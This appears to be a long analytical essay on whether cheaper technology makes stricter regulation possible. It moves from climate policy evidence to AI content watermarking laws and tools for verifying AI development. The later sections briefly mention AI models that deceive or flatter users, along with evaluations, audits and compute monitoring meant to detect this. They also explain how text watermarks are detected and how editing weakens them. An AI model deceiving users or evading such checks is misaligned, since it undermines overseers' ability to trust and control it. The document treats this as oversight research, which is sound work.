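A single case such as Canada's carbon tax is not enough to separate the effect of cost from that of elections, oil prices or a new leader. A study of many countries could in principle do better by checking whether those where clean technology became cheaper also adopted stricter limits. The effect of cost is still hard to isolate because strict policy lowers costs, low costs may make strict policy easier to adopt, and both have changed over time for other reasons.

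Suppose two countries start with the same solar costs and the same score on an index of policy strictness. Over ten years, growing public concern about the climate adds 1 point to each score. Each $10 fall in the cost of solar power adds another 0.1 points.

| | Solar cost at start | Solar cost after ten years | Strictness at start | Strictness after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | $100 | $40 | 1.0 | 2.6 |
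| Country B | $100 | $60 | 1.0 | 2.4 |

A straight line fitted to these four observations gives a rise of 0.29 points for each $10 fall in cost. This is almost three times the true effect, because the estimate also includes the effect of public concern. Comparing the two countries' changes gives the right answer. Country A's cost fell by $20 more than country B's and its score rose by 0.2 points more, which is 0.1 points for every $10.

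The comparison is misleading if the countries differ in ways that affect both cost and policy. Country A's voters may have cared more about the climate, leading their government to subsidise solar power, which made its cost fall faster. If their concern would have raised the country's score by 0.1 whatever solar power cost, then cost explains only half of the 0.2 difference, and the comparison gives twice the true effect.

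### What measures of strictness leave out

The best-known measure of policy strictness is the OECD's Environmental Policy Stringency index. It scores countries from 0 to 6, giving equal weight to policies that price pollution, policies that restrict it, and policies that support technology. The restrictions it counts are mainly limits on air pollutants, so a date for closing coal plants has little effect on a country's score.

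Averaging the groups can also hide a shift to stricter limits. Suppose a country scores 2 for pricing, 2 for restrictions and 6 for technology support. As solar power gets cheaper, the government cuts its subsidies to a score of 2 and raises the other two scores to 4. Its limits are much stricter, but its average is still 3.3. *Exploratory Modelling of Multi-System Transformation Pathways from Real-World Data* (2026), a paper on modelling how industries change together, suggests adding information on carbon prices and standards to the index where relevant. The paper also counts enforcement and the stability of commitments as part of strictness, and these are harder to score.

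A carbon price is easier to compare across countries, but it misses rules such as the European air-quality law that closed British coal plants. It also has to be adjusted for coverage, since a price of €80 a tonne on 40 percent of emissions averages only €32 across all emissions. In an emissions trading system with a fixed cap, cheaper solar power reduces demand for allowances and so lowers their price. Measuring strictness by that price could therefore make cheap technology appear to weaken policy when the cap has not changed.

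Anderson, Böhmelt and Ward (2017), in *Public opinion and environmental policy output*, counted the new renewable-energy policies that European democracies introduced each year between 1974 and 2015. The average was just under one per country per year. Governments introduced more of them after the public had shifted towards putting the environment first, so public concern is a serious alternative to cost as an explanation for new policies. But the count gives an information campaign the same weight as a national feed-in tariff, and it leaves out carbon taxes.

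### The order in which countries adopt policies

Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff (2022), in the International Monetary Fund working paper *Policy Sequencing Towards Carbon Pricing*, tested whether other policies prepare the way for a carbon price. They used a database of climate policies in the G20 economies and 18 other large emitters, and sorted the policies into six sectors and eight types, including subsidies, regulations, research funding and carbon pricing. For each of the 28 possible pairs of types, they worked out which type countries usually adopted first, and then combined the pairs into an overall order.

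By the end of 2020, 15 of the countries had a national carbon price. In 12 of them, carbon pricing was the last of the eight policy types to be adopted. If the order were random, it would have come last in about two. *Policy sequencing towards carbon pricing among the world's largest emitters*, the version published in *Nature Climate Change*, describes such sequences as a consistent pattern.

They also scored each country from 0 to 48 by how many combinations of policy type and sector it had used. In the year a country adopted a carbon price, its score was on average about 11 points higher than that of a randomly chosen country without one. The gap shrank and became less certain when they controlled for characteristics such as income and fossil-fuel reserves, so part of it probably exists because some kinds of country adopt more climate policies of every sort. Countries with higher scores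 also tended to start with a higher carbon price, though that result depends more on which countries are in the sample.

The sample probably makes the pattern look stronger than it is. Linsenmeier and his co-authors left out Norway, Sweden, Finland, Poland and Denmark because the database was incomplete for them. All five introduced carbon taxes between 1990 and 1992, when they must have had few other climate policies. Five of the remaining 15 adopters joined the EU's emissions trading system through a single decision, which the paper dates to 2003, so the 15 represent about 11 separate decisions. The working paper also treats South Korea and Australia as countries without a carbon price, although South Korea began emissions trading in 2015 and Australia had a carbon price from 2012 to 2014.

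Even if governments reliably adopted these policies in the same order, that would not prove that the earlier ones led to carbon pricing. Carbon pricing is a newer idea than efficiency standards and would tend to come late anyway. A government that already plans a carbon price may also subsidise clean technology first to make the price easier to bear, so the planned price would have caused the subsidy. Linsenmeier and colleagues discuss this possibility and do not claim to have shown causation.

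Their data do not include the cost of clean technology. The closest evidence is that, after allowing for differences between countries, recent adopters had used fewer other policies first. When Canada adopted its national carbon price, for example, it had far fewer policies in place than France had in 2003. Cheaper clean technology would explain this, because countries would need less preparation, but so would imitation, because a government that can copy a working scheme also needs less.

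Cost is missing from other research too. Neither Jewell and co-authors nor Bi and co-authors used it to predict membership in the coal alliance. In *Political enablers of ambitious climate policies*, Montfort, Fesenfeld and colleagues reviewed 120 articles on barriers to climate policy, but left technological and economic factors out of their framework to concentrate on political ones that governments can change soon. That is a reasonable choice for advising governments, but it means that political scientists and economists have often studied politics and costs separately.

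### What American renewable mandates cost

Many American states require electricity companies to get a rising share of their power from sources such as wind and solar. Economists at the University of Chicago compared changes in electricity prices and carbon emissions after states passed such a mandate with changes elsewhere. Seven years after passage, prices were 11 percent higher and emissions 11 to 24 percent lower. The economists' preferred estimates of the cost of avoiding a ton of carbon dioxide range from $80 to $210.

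For a household that would otherwise pay $100 a month, an 11 percent increase is $11, far more than the $1 charge that just under half of voters accepted in Pielke's poll. The mandates passed anyway, probably because voters paid the cost through their ordinary bills. The estimate may be too high if the states that passed mandates also spent more on their grids for other reasons, which a comparison between states can only partly correct for.

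The Chicago economists also found that each further increase in required renewable power has cost less over time, as wind and solar have become cheaper, though they call this evidence suggestive. The finding supports the first step in the argument that cheap substitutes lead to stricter limits, but the study does not test whether states raised their mandates in response. Stokes and Warshaw (2017), in *Renewable energy policy design and framing influence public support*, note that several states had instead weakened their renewable-energy policies since 2011, a period when solar costs were falling fast.

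### Chinese factories as an outside cause of cheap panels

Researchers can separate the effect of cost from that of politics by studying a fall in price that a country's own politics did not cause, such as the fall in the price of Chinese solar panels. VoxChina's *Ray of Hope?* summarises research by Banares-Sanchez and colleagues (2026), who used differences in the timing and generosity of Chinese local governments' solar subsidies to estimate their effects. They found that the subsidies were a major cause of the industry's growth. Production subsidies raised output, innovation and productivity, especially in cities that also paid for research. Installation subsidies did little for local manufacturers, because buyers mostly got their panels from other Chinese cities.

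For Chile and Morocco, the cause of cheaper solar panels was external, because Chinese mayors did not set subsidies in response to climate politics in those countries. The argument is weaker for Germany and Spain, whose own subsidies created much of the early demand for Chinese panels.

The world price of solar panels is roughly the same for every country in a given year, so a study that uses only that price cannot separate its effect from those of other worldwide events, such as the IPCC's 2018 report. The research on Chinese cities covers only output and innovation, not other countries' laws.

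### Testing which change came first

Another approach uses only the timing of changes. In a Granger test, named after the economist Clive Granger, researchers forecast one series from its own past values, then check whether adding past values of a second series improves the forecast. If adding last year's solar price improves a forecast of this year's carbon price, solar prices "Granger-cause" carbon prices.

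The test shows less than its name suggests. When investors build early because they expect a limit, the test will show that cheap panels came first, even though the expected limit prompted the investment. Dugoua partly avoided this problem in studying ozone because she had monthly data on patent applications around a treaty with a known date, but the timing of climate laws is rarely that clear.

In the conference abstract *Which drives what?*, Chaianong, Lilliestam and Milioritsas proposed a test of this kind for national targets, carbon prices and emission cuts over about 20 years in OECD, G20 and BRICS countries. One question was whether past emission cuts make stricter policy feasible. The abstract does not list technology cost among the factors to be tested, and 20 yearly observations are few for tests run country by country.

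### Survey experiments on costs and support

Survey experiments can show cause and effect because researchers choose at random who receives which information. One experiment gave some German property owners full details of the costs, requirements and deadlines of the 2023 heating law. The owners learned the facts, but this had no significant effect on their support for the law or their plans to replace their heating. Their existing views on the environment predicted their responses much better than the information did. The experiment didn't change what owners would have to pay, so it doesn't show whether cheap heat pumps would have changed their views.

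Explaining a policy can raise support for it, at least for a while. *Increasing the acceptability of carbon taxation* describes an experiment in which 2,688 Americans watched videos that explained a carbon tax, corrected false beliefs about what other people think of climate action, or did both. Support rose at first and then faded over several months. Among people who saw the combined video, strong opposition stayed more than 20 percent lower, which may matter more to a politician than a brief rise in mild support.

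In surveys of 40,000 people in 20 countries, support for climate policies depended on whether people thought the policies would cut emissions, hurt poor households or cost their own household money. Lower costs should ease the last two concerns. In the United States, Stokes and Warshaw found that most people in most states supported renewable mandates, but that a mandate's design and how the question described it could greatly change that support.

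Telling people that clean energy is doing well might also reduce their interest in further rules. A study that used differences in incentives to install rooftop solar panels found that visible panels made people more likely to accept basic climate science, but that people worried less about the effects of climate change where there were more panels. According to *Good news about good news*, earlier evidence on how the public reacts to progress is mixed. These findings give some support to the argument from Texas that a successful technology can weaken demand for limits.

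### Do solar panels change their owners' politics?

American households with solar panels vote at rates six to nine percentage points higher than their neighbours, according to research that Resul Umit cites. To test whether panels cause such differences, Umit (2021), in *Solar Panels and Political Attitudes*, used surveys that return to the same households in Germany, Britain and Switzerland, with more than 160,000 respondents in all. In a simple comparison, solar owners were more interested in politics, by about a sixth of a point on the British scale. When he compared each person's answers before and after getting panels, the difference disappeared in all three countries. Owners also did not become more likely to identify with a green party.

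By contrast, Comin and Rode (2023), in *Do Green Users Become Green Voters?*, concluded that solar panels increased the Green vote in the German state of Baden-Württemberg. They compared about 1,100 municipalities over elections from the late 1990s to 2021, using how well each town's roofs suit solar panels to isolate the panels' effect. That suitability depends partly on which way the roofs face, which often follows the path of a road or river and should have nothing to do with how people vote. Towns with more suitable roofs got more panels, and their Green vote grew faster.

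The estimated effect is suspiciously large. Each additional 1 percent of residential buildings with panels raised the Green share by 0.83 percentage points. In a town with 1,000 residential buildings and two voters in each, panels on ten more buildings would bring the Greens about 17 extra votes, though only 20 voters live in those buildings. The margin of error runs from about 3 votes to about 30, so the effect could be smaller. Over the whole period, the estimate implies a 12.9-point rise in the Green vote, while the actual rise was 7.8 points in federal elections and 20.4 in state elections. Comin and Rode advise caution about extending the short-run effect over decades.

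They also used the German survey that Umit had used. People whose home had a solar system were more likely to move towards the Greens later, but only if they owned the home. Green supporters were no more likely than others to install panels, which is evidence against the idea that supporting the Greens led people to install them. Their household analysis compared different people, allowing for income, education and region. Umit's before-and-after comparison deals better with lasting differences between people, so his result is more reliable for individual households. However, he measured settled party identification and could have missed small shifts in support.

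Comin and Rode found no sign that solar panel owners were voting Green to reward the party for generous feed-in tariffs, since the effect of panels on the Green vote was no larger in years when the tariffs were high. They think living with panels changed people's values. Large solar parks and wind farms, which don't directly involve households, had no such effect.

In Belgium, De Groote, Gautier and Verboven (2024) found that governing parties lost votes in municipalities where many households had taken up a very generous solar subsidy, which electricity customers had partly paid for through surcharges. Most of the lost votes came from people without panels, who turned to anti-establishment parties.

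### Jobs in clean industry

If support for clean industry creates voters who want limits, places with more clean jobs should vote differently. In *Climate Politics in the United States*, Bombardini, Finan and colleagues (2025) matched American voting results from 2000 to 2020, for areas of roughly a thousand voters, with the share of local jobs in low-carbon ("green") and high-carbon ("brown") industries. They compared areas within the same congressional district, where voters choose between the same candidates. They also checked their results by isolating the job changes caused by national trends in each industry.

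A typical (one standard deviation) increase in the green share of jobs raised the Democratic margin by 0.34 percentage points, while a typical increase in the brown share, 1.75 points, lowered it by 0.62. Party votes are a fair stand-in for support for limits in the United States, since 211 of 255 House Democrats but only 8 Republicans voted for the 2009 bill to cap emissions. The effects are small and would change the result only in very close races. They also suggest that a typical change in brown jobs affects the vote more than a typical change in green jobs, as the sceptics would expect.

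Bombardini and her co-authors then used a model of elections to project the effects to 2050. Under the worst climate scenario, the chance that the House passes a carbon-pricing bill rises by 9 percentage points, even though both parties move slightly to the right on climate policy. That gain comes from both hotter weather and green jobs. The model assumes that voters in 2050 will react much as they did between 2000 and 2020.

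### A study that could settle the question

None of these studies shows whether cheaper clean technology made any government adopt a stricter limit. A better test would combine the world price of solar panels with something that varies between countries and that politics cannot change, such as sunshine.

Suppose the yearly cost of a solar plant is 8 percent of its construction cost, and coal power costs $60 per megawatt-hour everywhere. In a sunny country, where each kilowatt of panels generates 2 megawatt-hours a year, solar power matches the price of coal power once plants cost $1,500 per kilowatt. In a cloudy country, where each kilowatt generates 1 megawatt-hour a year, the cost must fall to $750. Solar power therefore matches coal years earlier in the sunny country, for reasons unrelated to its voters or coal companies.

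Researchers could then check whether limits on coal follow each country's crossing date. They would need to record limits separately from subsidies, include repeals, and check that sunny and cloudy countries were tightening their rules at the same pace beforehand. Comparing countries that make panels with those that only import them would also show how much a domestic industry matters. American states would be a useful second sample because they have the same federal government and panel prices but differ in sunshine and set their own mandates.

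The main difficulty is the small number of cases. Few governments have set binding limits on coal power, and EU members often act together, so the test might detect a large effect of cost but miss a modest one. Sunny countries are also poorer on average and pay higher interest on loans, so the calculation of the crossing date would have to include those rates.

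## AI content labels: did the law wait for the marking tools?

AI content labels are a more recent test of whether laws wait for cheap tools. Several governments now require AI companies to mark the images, sound, video or text their systems generate, so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. Both the tools and the laws are only a few years old, and most have exact dates. Marking became cheap early, but it still works poorly for text, and some governments required it for text anyway.

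### Signed records and hidden signals

Provenance data is signed information, attached to a file, that records how the file was made. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded in 2021. A program that follows the standard computes a short number, called a hash, from the contents of an image, then signs the hash and a record of the image's origin with a secret key. A checking tool recomputes the hash and confirms the signature with the matching public certificate. If anyone has changed the image since it was signed, the hashes no longer match.

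The signature proves who made the record, but not that the picture is truthful. The record is also easy to lose, because many websites and apps discard it when they convert or republish a file. Plain text copied from a chat window can't carry the record at all.

A watermark is a hidden statistical signal in the content itself. Google DeepMind's SynthID slightly alters an image's pixels or a recording's frequencies. According to Infostart's *Mostantól vízjelezni kell az AI által készített képeket, videókat, szövegeket* (2026), detectors can still find such a signal after someone crops or compresses the image. But a watermark carries much less information than a signed record, and only the right detector can read it.

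### A watermark test on 200 words

Text is harder to watermark than images because a program can vary only the choice of words. A method that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023 uses a secret key and the preceding word to split the vocabulary in half at every step. When several words would fit, the model is slightly more likely to choose one from the favoured half.

Someone who writes 200 words without the key will land on the favoured list about 100 times. Suppose a detector finds 130. The typical deviation for 200 even chances is √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) = √50, or about 7.1 words, so the test score is

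z = (130 − 100) ÷ √50 = 30 ÷ √50 ≈ 4.2

Unmarked text would reach 130 by chance about once in 75,000 tries, so a university that checked 20,000 human-written essays a year at this threshold would wrongly flag about one every four years.

Detection is much less reliable on short passages. If 26 words out of 40 are on the list, the share is still 65 percent, but the score is only 1.9. Unmarked text scores that high about once in 25 tries, so the university would wrongly flag about 800 essays. Editing also weakens the signal. If a person rewrites half of the 200 words, the expected count falls to 115 and the score to 2.1. These figures assume that each word is an independent draw, but writers repeat phrases, so a well-designed detector counts each repeated phrase only once.

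Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses a version of Google's text method that has no favoured list. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that a model normally uses a random number to choose between equally good words, such as "overcast" and "grey". With the watermark, it uses the key and the last few words instead. A detector with the key then checks whether the choices match the key more often than they would by chance. The signal is weaker in factual passages and computer code because they leave fewer free choices.

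### The order of tools and laws

| Date | Marking tools | Laws |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | C2PA is two months old | The European Commission proposes the AI Act, without a duty to embed marks |
| January 2022 | C2PA publishes its first standard | |
| Late 2022 | Scott Aaronson proposes a text watermark | China issues its deep-synthesis rules, in force from January 2023 |
| August 2023 | Google launches SynthID for images | |
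| December 2023 | | EU negotiators agree on the AI Act, now with a marking duty |
| May 2024 | Google extends SynthID to text and video | |
| September 2024 | | California adopts its AI Transparency Act |
| October 2024 | Google publishes its text method in *Nature* | |
| December 2024 | | South Korea's parliament passes its AI Basic Act |
| September 2025 | | China's labelling measures take effect |
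| February 2026 | | India's labelling rules take effect |
| August 2026 | Anthropic announces text watermarks | Article 50 of the AI Act begins to apply |
| December 2026 | | The EU's grace period for older systems ends |

China acted first, before there was a common marking tool. Its deep-synthesis rules, which covered software that generates or alters media, required providers to add marks that did not interfere with use. C2PA had already published a standard by then, but SynthID did not exist and the rules did not prescribe a method. China set a detailed technical standard only in 2025, alongside its labelling measures.

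In the EU, whether the law or the marking tools came first depends on the type of content. For images, negotiators could point to a published standard and a commercial watermark. For text, they agreed on the duty to mark it about five months before Google announced text watermarks in its Gemini chatbot. Researchers had already proposed methods, so text marking in 2023 was at roughly the same stage as the refrigerant HFC-134a in 1987, with specialists knowing how to do it but companies not yet doing it on a large scale.

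Between the Commission's 2021 proposal and the 2023 agreement, ChatGPT appeared (November 2022) and realistic fake images spread widely (spring 2023). Public alarm could explain the new duty even if nobody had improved the tools.

### What the laws require in December 2026

| Law | Hidden mark | Does it cover text? | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's labelling measures | Required in file data, with watermarks encouraged | Yes | In force since 1 September 2025 |
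| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Can replace a visible label in many cases | Yes | In force since 22 January 2026, with at least a year's grace on fines |
| India's amended internet rules | Required where technically feasible | No | In force since 20 February 2026 |
| California's AI Transparency Act | Required from large providers | No | Start date moved to 2 August 2026 by a 2025 amendment |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Required from all providers | Yes | In force since 2 August 2026, and since 2 December for older systems |

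The EU's December date comes from its 2026 omnibus law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. The law gave providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August four extra months to start marking, so that they could adapt "without disrupting the market". The Commission had first proposed a longer delay of six months, according to CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*. Companies do not have to mark what their systems generated before August, according to PPC Land's *Claude text gains invisible watermarks across 5 Anthropic products*.

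The omnibus is better known for postponing the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems by a year or more. Lawmakers gave a different reason for that delay, saying that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. So the EU held back the rules whose supporting tools were missing and let the marking duty start almost on time. This is some of the best evidence in the AI case that the availability of tools affects when rules apply, but it doesn't show that it affects whether they are adopted.

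Companies that break the marking rule face fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to William Fry's *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published*. The rule also applies to businesses that build a product on another company's model. Conventus Law's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* argues that these businesses are the most likely to break it by accident.

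Whoever publishes a deepfake must also label it visibly. The same applies to AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and a named publisher takes responsibility. Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026) explains that a company cannot rely on the hidden mark for this, because viewers can't see it. The EU went beyond labels for sexual images of real people made without their consent and images of child sexual abuse, where a label would do little for the people shown. Since 2 December it has banned AI systems meant to produce such images.

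### Did lawmakers rely on the tools?

The AI Act's *Recital 133* lists watermarks, metadata and cryptographic proof of origin as available techniques for marking AI content. *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe* (2025) reports that a French ethics committee and a 2023 G7 meeting in Japan had already discussed marking text. In July 2023, leading American developers, including OpenAI and Google, also promised the White House that they would develop ways to mark AI content, which gave lawmakers the companies' own assurance that it could be done.

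The laws' wording suggests lawmakers also knew the tools were imperfect. Article 50 requires marks to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable only "as far as this is technically feasible", and it takes cost into account. California and India use the same kind of qualification, so the duty can become stricter as the tools improve, without a new vote in parliament.

This qualification makes Article 50 more like California's 1963 exhaust law than the American Clean Air Act of 1970. Carmakers could slow down the California law by saying that no suitable technology was available. An AI developer could argue that a stronger watermark is not feasible, and regulators would find this hard to check because the developer controls the model.

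California and India left text out of their labeling laws. That fits the view that lawmakers wait for workable tools before setting limits, since marking works worst on text. But most of the scandals behind these laws involved fake pictures, voices and videos, so lawmakers may have left text out because it worried them less.

### What the code of practice adds

Because the AI Act does not name a technology, the Commission arranged for outside experts to write a code of practice with companies, researchers and campaigners. *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (European Commission, 2026) announced the final version on 10 June, less than eight weeks before the duty began. About 190 organisations signed the code in July, according to Anthropic.

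The code calls for providers to use at least two layers of marking, digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark, because neither meets the legal test alone (ChannelNews' *AI Act*). The news industry's standards body, IPTC, reports that signatories must also keep, as far as they can, any marks already on material their systems process, and must forbid users from deliberately removing them.

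Signing the code of practice is voluntary and does not prove compliance. According to Mondaq's *Commission Assesses Code Of Practice On Transparency Of AI-generated Content*, the Commission decided in July that companies may rely on the code, but regulators can still examine what they do. The omnibus also removed the Commission's power to approve such codes through binding legislation.

The hardest requirement is that different companies' marks should work together. The European Commission's *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (May 2026) found that no existing method could meet it without an agreement among providers and regulators. Each company has its own key, so better software would not solve the problem. Someone checking an essay for ten developers' marks would need ten detectors. If each detector wrongly flags one human text in 1,000, together they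 wrongly flag about one in 100.

Shared detection has the increasing returns Barrett described, because a single detector that covered every large developer would be far more useful than any of the ten detectors alone. The code sets 2 February 2027 as the date for detectors to work together, according to PPC Land. That part of the code does force the development of new technology, because the tools did not exist when the drafters set the date.

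### Companies for and against

The clearest sign that companies needed a law to make them mark AI content comes from OpenAI. In August 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had a text watermark that was 99.9 percent effective on long enough passages and had been ready for about a year. OpenAI had not released it. In a company survey, almost a third of loyal ChatGPT users said they would use the chatbot less if it watermarked their text and a rival did not.

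The marking tool cost almost nothing to run, so the usual gap in running costs could not have been the obstacle. The obstacle was that a company that marked its text could lose customers to competitors that didn't. A rule that binds every company removes most of that risk. Refrigerator makers had the same reason not to give up CFCs on their own.

Companies have supported laws that suited tools they already had. In August 2024 OpenAI, Adobe and Microsoft backed a California bill on content provenance. All three belonged to C2PA, whose standard would have been an obvious way to comply. A few months earlier, a trade group representing Adobe and Microsoft had called the bill "unworkable", but the two companies backed it after legislators amended it. The bill never became law. The companies' support resembles DuPont's support for limits on CFCs, although they would have gained mainly from wider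 use of their standard, since they do not sell the marks.

In India, an industry association whose members include Google and Meta objected to a draft rule requiring labels to cover a tenth of an image, and the government dropped that requirement. *The AI Act's AI Watermarking Requirement Is a Misstep* (2024), from the think tank Center for Data Innovation, argued that a watermark cannot simultaneously have all the qualities the EU law requires, because improving one often weakens another. The Commission's study of text partly supports this, but if the think tank expected the requirement to be unworkable, it was too pessimistic, because the law requires only what is feasible.

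After Anthropic announced its watermark, some users complained that steering word choice must make the writing worse. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) cites Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the code. She said quality suffers only in very short texts, and that the drafters set the threshold at 200 tokens, about 150 words, after discussing it with the main providers. Google had earlier compared users' ratings of marked and unmarked answers in Gemini and found no significant difference. That is good evidence on quality, though Google both built the tool and ran the test.

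### Did the laws spread the tools?

The EU law almost certainly prompted Anthropic to watermark text. The company gives compliance with the AI Act as its reason, and it had not announced a text watermark before the duty took effect. The November version of Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 18 models, including several released before August, though some of the older ones carry marks only on certain services. A company acting on its own initiative would have had little reason to add marks to old models weeks before a legal deadline.

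The effect also reached beyond Europe, because Anthropic does not yet have a durable way to limit the watermark by region and so applies it worldwide. It is still considering other approaches and could stop marking output outside Europe if it finds one. The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide* points out that Anthropic presented the change as a legal obligation, not a voluntary effort.

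The case that the law drove marking is weaker for images. Google launched SynthID a year before the AI Act entered into force, and by November 2025 it said it had marked more than 20 billion items. C2PA and its affiliates had more than 6,000 members by early 2026, The Next Web reports, though companies were using the standard unevenly. Google and the members of C2PA would probably have gone on marking images without Article 50, but they may have done some of the work because they expected a law like it.

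Voluntary marking left gaps among smaller providers. Bram Rijsbosch and colleagues examined 50 widely used image generators in early 2025 and found that only 38 percent marked their images adequately. The study predates the EU's marking duty, so repeating it in 2027 would show how much the law changed marking practices.

### What reaches readers

A mark is useful only if it is still attached when the content reaches the reader and somebody checks it. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with C2PA data to eight social media platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, and it put the notice in the description. That same month Indicator, a publication about online deception, posted 516 AI-generated items on several large platforms, which correctly labelled only about 30 percent of them.

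Both tests concern platforms, and Article 50 does not directly require platforms to read or display marks. Platforms also have a commercial reason not to do so. Uuk cites Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge, who told Politico that people engage less with content once they know a machine made it. China's measures, by contrast, require platforms to check uploaded files for marks and label what they find. From January 2027, California's amended law will require large platforms to show provenance data.

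Detectors are hard for outsiders to test. Anthropic offers a free tool for checking files, but its text detector is in private preview, open to groups such as regulators, journalists, researchers and schools. Neither of Anthropic's two explanations gives an error rate. Detectors that work without a key, by looking for typical features of machine writing, performed poorly early on. OpenAI withdrew its detector in July 2023, after it caught only 26 percent of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9 percent of human text.

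A correct detection can also mislead, because Claude's watermark shows that Claude probably chose many of the words but can't distinguish text it wrote from text it heavily edited. If a student writes an essay in Hungarian and asks Claude to translate it, the English version carries a full watermark even though the ideas are the student's own. A missing mark proves even less, since the text may come from an older model, a rewritten draft, or free software that never added one. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports the same limits.

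European Law Blog's *Full Steam Ahead, But Towards What?* describes experiments in which people who saw labels on some content became more inclined to believe content without them. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 pictures in a news feed are AI-generated, and the platform labels 30 of those. Of the 970 unlabelled pictures, 70 are AI-generated, or about 7 percent, compared with 10 percent of the feed before labelling. Readers would be right to trust an unlabelled picture slightly more, but those who assume the platform has caught every fake will trust it far too much. People who make fakes to deceive also have the least reason to label them.

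## Could cheap testing and verification make stricter AI rules possible?

A watermark shows which company's model probably generated a text, but stricter AI rules, such as a ban on certain kinds of training or a limit on how fast models improve, would need evidence about what a model can do and how a company uses its computers. In a 2026 essay, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt urged engineers who care about AI governance to build tools that supply this evidence. He heads Transluce, a nonprofit research group that makes some of them.

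### Steinhardt's argument

Steinhardt thinks safety research inside an AI company does little to change the company's incentives, so its leaders can drop it when competition intensifies. He also warns engineers against moving into politics, where many experienced people already work. He recommends building technology that changes what governments and companies know, what they gain by behaving well and which options they have. Such technology either measures something or makes good practice cheap.

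A rolling road tests every car against the same resistance, which let American regulators compare fuel use and set fuel-economy standards. Infrared images taken from space traced methane leaks to particular operators, and Steinhardt credits them with the EU's methane rules for imported fuel. In November 2026 the European Parliament voted to delay those rules, so good measurement may help a government adopt a rule without ensuring that it takes effect on time. Steinhardt also cites solar power, vaccines and pasteurised milk as examples of lower cost.

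For AI, Steinhardt praises METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models. METR estimates the length of the tasks AI agents can complete by themselves, measured by how long a person would need. He would like public scores for flattery and deception too, so that companies compete on them as carmakers do on fuel economy. Laws in the EU and California already call for developers to evaluate their models with good methods, but each developer largely chooses its own, so regulators struggle to compare the results. Common tests and a standard way to count the computing used in training would make those laws easier to enforce.

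Steinhardt thinks voters and policymakers want regulation, and that the main things missing are measurements, cheap tests and well-specified options. His organisation would benefit if governments agreed.

### Meters and substitutes

Some of Steinhardt's examples are substitutes and others are meters. A solar farm can replace a coal plant, so it lowers the cost of obeying a limit on coal. A meter mainly lowers the cost of enforcing the limit.

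The American sulphur trading programme shows how continuous monitoring can help enforce a limit. In 1990 Congress capped sulphur dioxide from power stations, starting with the dirtiest plants in 1995, and let their owners trade allowances. Owners had to fit monitors that continuously measured the gas leaving each smokestack, and report the results to the EPA. A plant without enough allowances paid a fine of $2,000 for each extra ton, while an allowance cost about $70 to $200 in the first years. For an owner 1,000 tons over, allowances at $150 each would cost $150,000 and the fine would be $2 million, so cheating would pay only if the chance of detection were below 7.5 percent. The monitors made detection almost certain, and nearly every plant complied.

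But the monitors removed no sulphur. Owners cut emissions mainly by fitting scrubbers, which clean the exhaust gas, and by burning low-sulphur coal from Wyoming, which had become cheaper to transport after Congress deregulated the railways. The monitors do not explain the timing of the law either. The EPA had required them on some new plants since the 1970s, yet bills against acid rain failed throughout the 1980s, until President George H. W. Bush backed one.

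Cheap testing of AI agents has more in common with the smokestack monitors than with wind and solar power, though Steinhardt lists it beside wind and solar as a technology that could make good practice the default. A test can show that a model deceives its users, and buyers may then avoid it, but the test does not give the company an equally capable model that is honest.

Measurement can still make a limit cheaper to obey by allowing a narrower rule. Before sulphur trading, federal rules effectively required scrubbers on new coal plants, whatever coal they burned. Once the EPA could measure each plant's emissions, owners could choose the cheapest way to cut them. For AI, suppose a company spends $10 billion a year on computing, and governments want to stop a kind of research that uses 5 percent of it. If inspectors can recognise that research, the rule costs the company the use of $500 million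 of computing. If they can't, the only enforceable rule may be to shut down the whole data centre. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, warned in August 2026 that without better verification, slowing AI development could turn into stopping it.

### What the tools cost in 2026

The hardware prices below come from the Institute for Progress, and the figures for evaluation staff time come from Steinhardt. The audit figure comes from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which describes an AI testing group's study of OpenAI's models.

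| Tool | What an outsider could check | Published cost | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model evaluations | What a model can do and how it behaves in tests | Often person-months for one set of tests | In regular use, without common standards |
| Outside audits | Whether a company's safety claims are true | Six people for four months | First long pilots began in late 2026 |
| Compute accounting | How much computing a company uses, and for what kind of work | Hundreds of thousands of dollars for one advanced server to test on | Early research |
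| Secure enclaves | Which program ran, without seeing the secret data | More than $3 million for a full rack of test hardware | On sale, but not secure enough for a treaty |
| Cryptographic proofs | That a calculation ran as claimed | None found | Early research |

A secure enclave is a sealed part of a chip that runs a program on data hidden even from the machine's owner, then signs a statement of what it ran. A cryptographic proof gives similar assurance through mathematics, but producing one usually takes far more computing than the original calculation. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, also covers ways for two sides to check each other's hardware and code.

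A cheaper method is to rerun a random sample of a company's reported jobs and compare the results. If 1 percent of the reported jobs are false, checking 300 of them has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. If 0.1 percent are false, the chance drops to 26 percent. Sampling also misses any data centre that the company or country never reported. The Institute for Progress therefore wants intelligence agencies to look for hidden data centres, and says that verification can work only if each side is confident that the other has none.

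By one optimistic count, barely 50 people worldwide work on technical AI verification. Most of the promising methods have no working prototype, and an ideal cluster for developing them might cost tens of millions of dollars.

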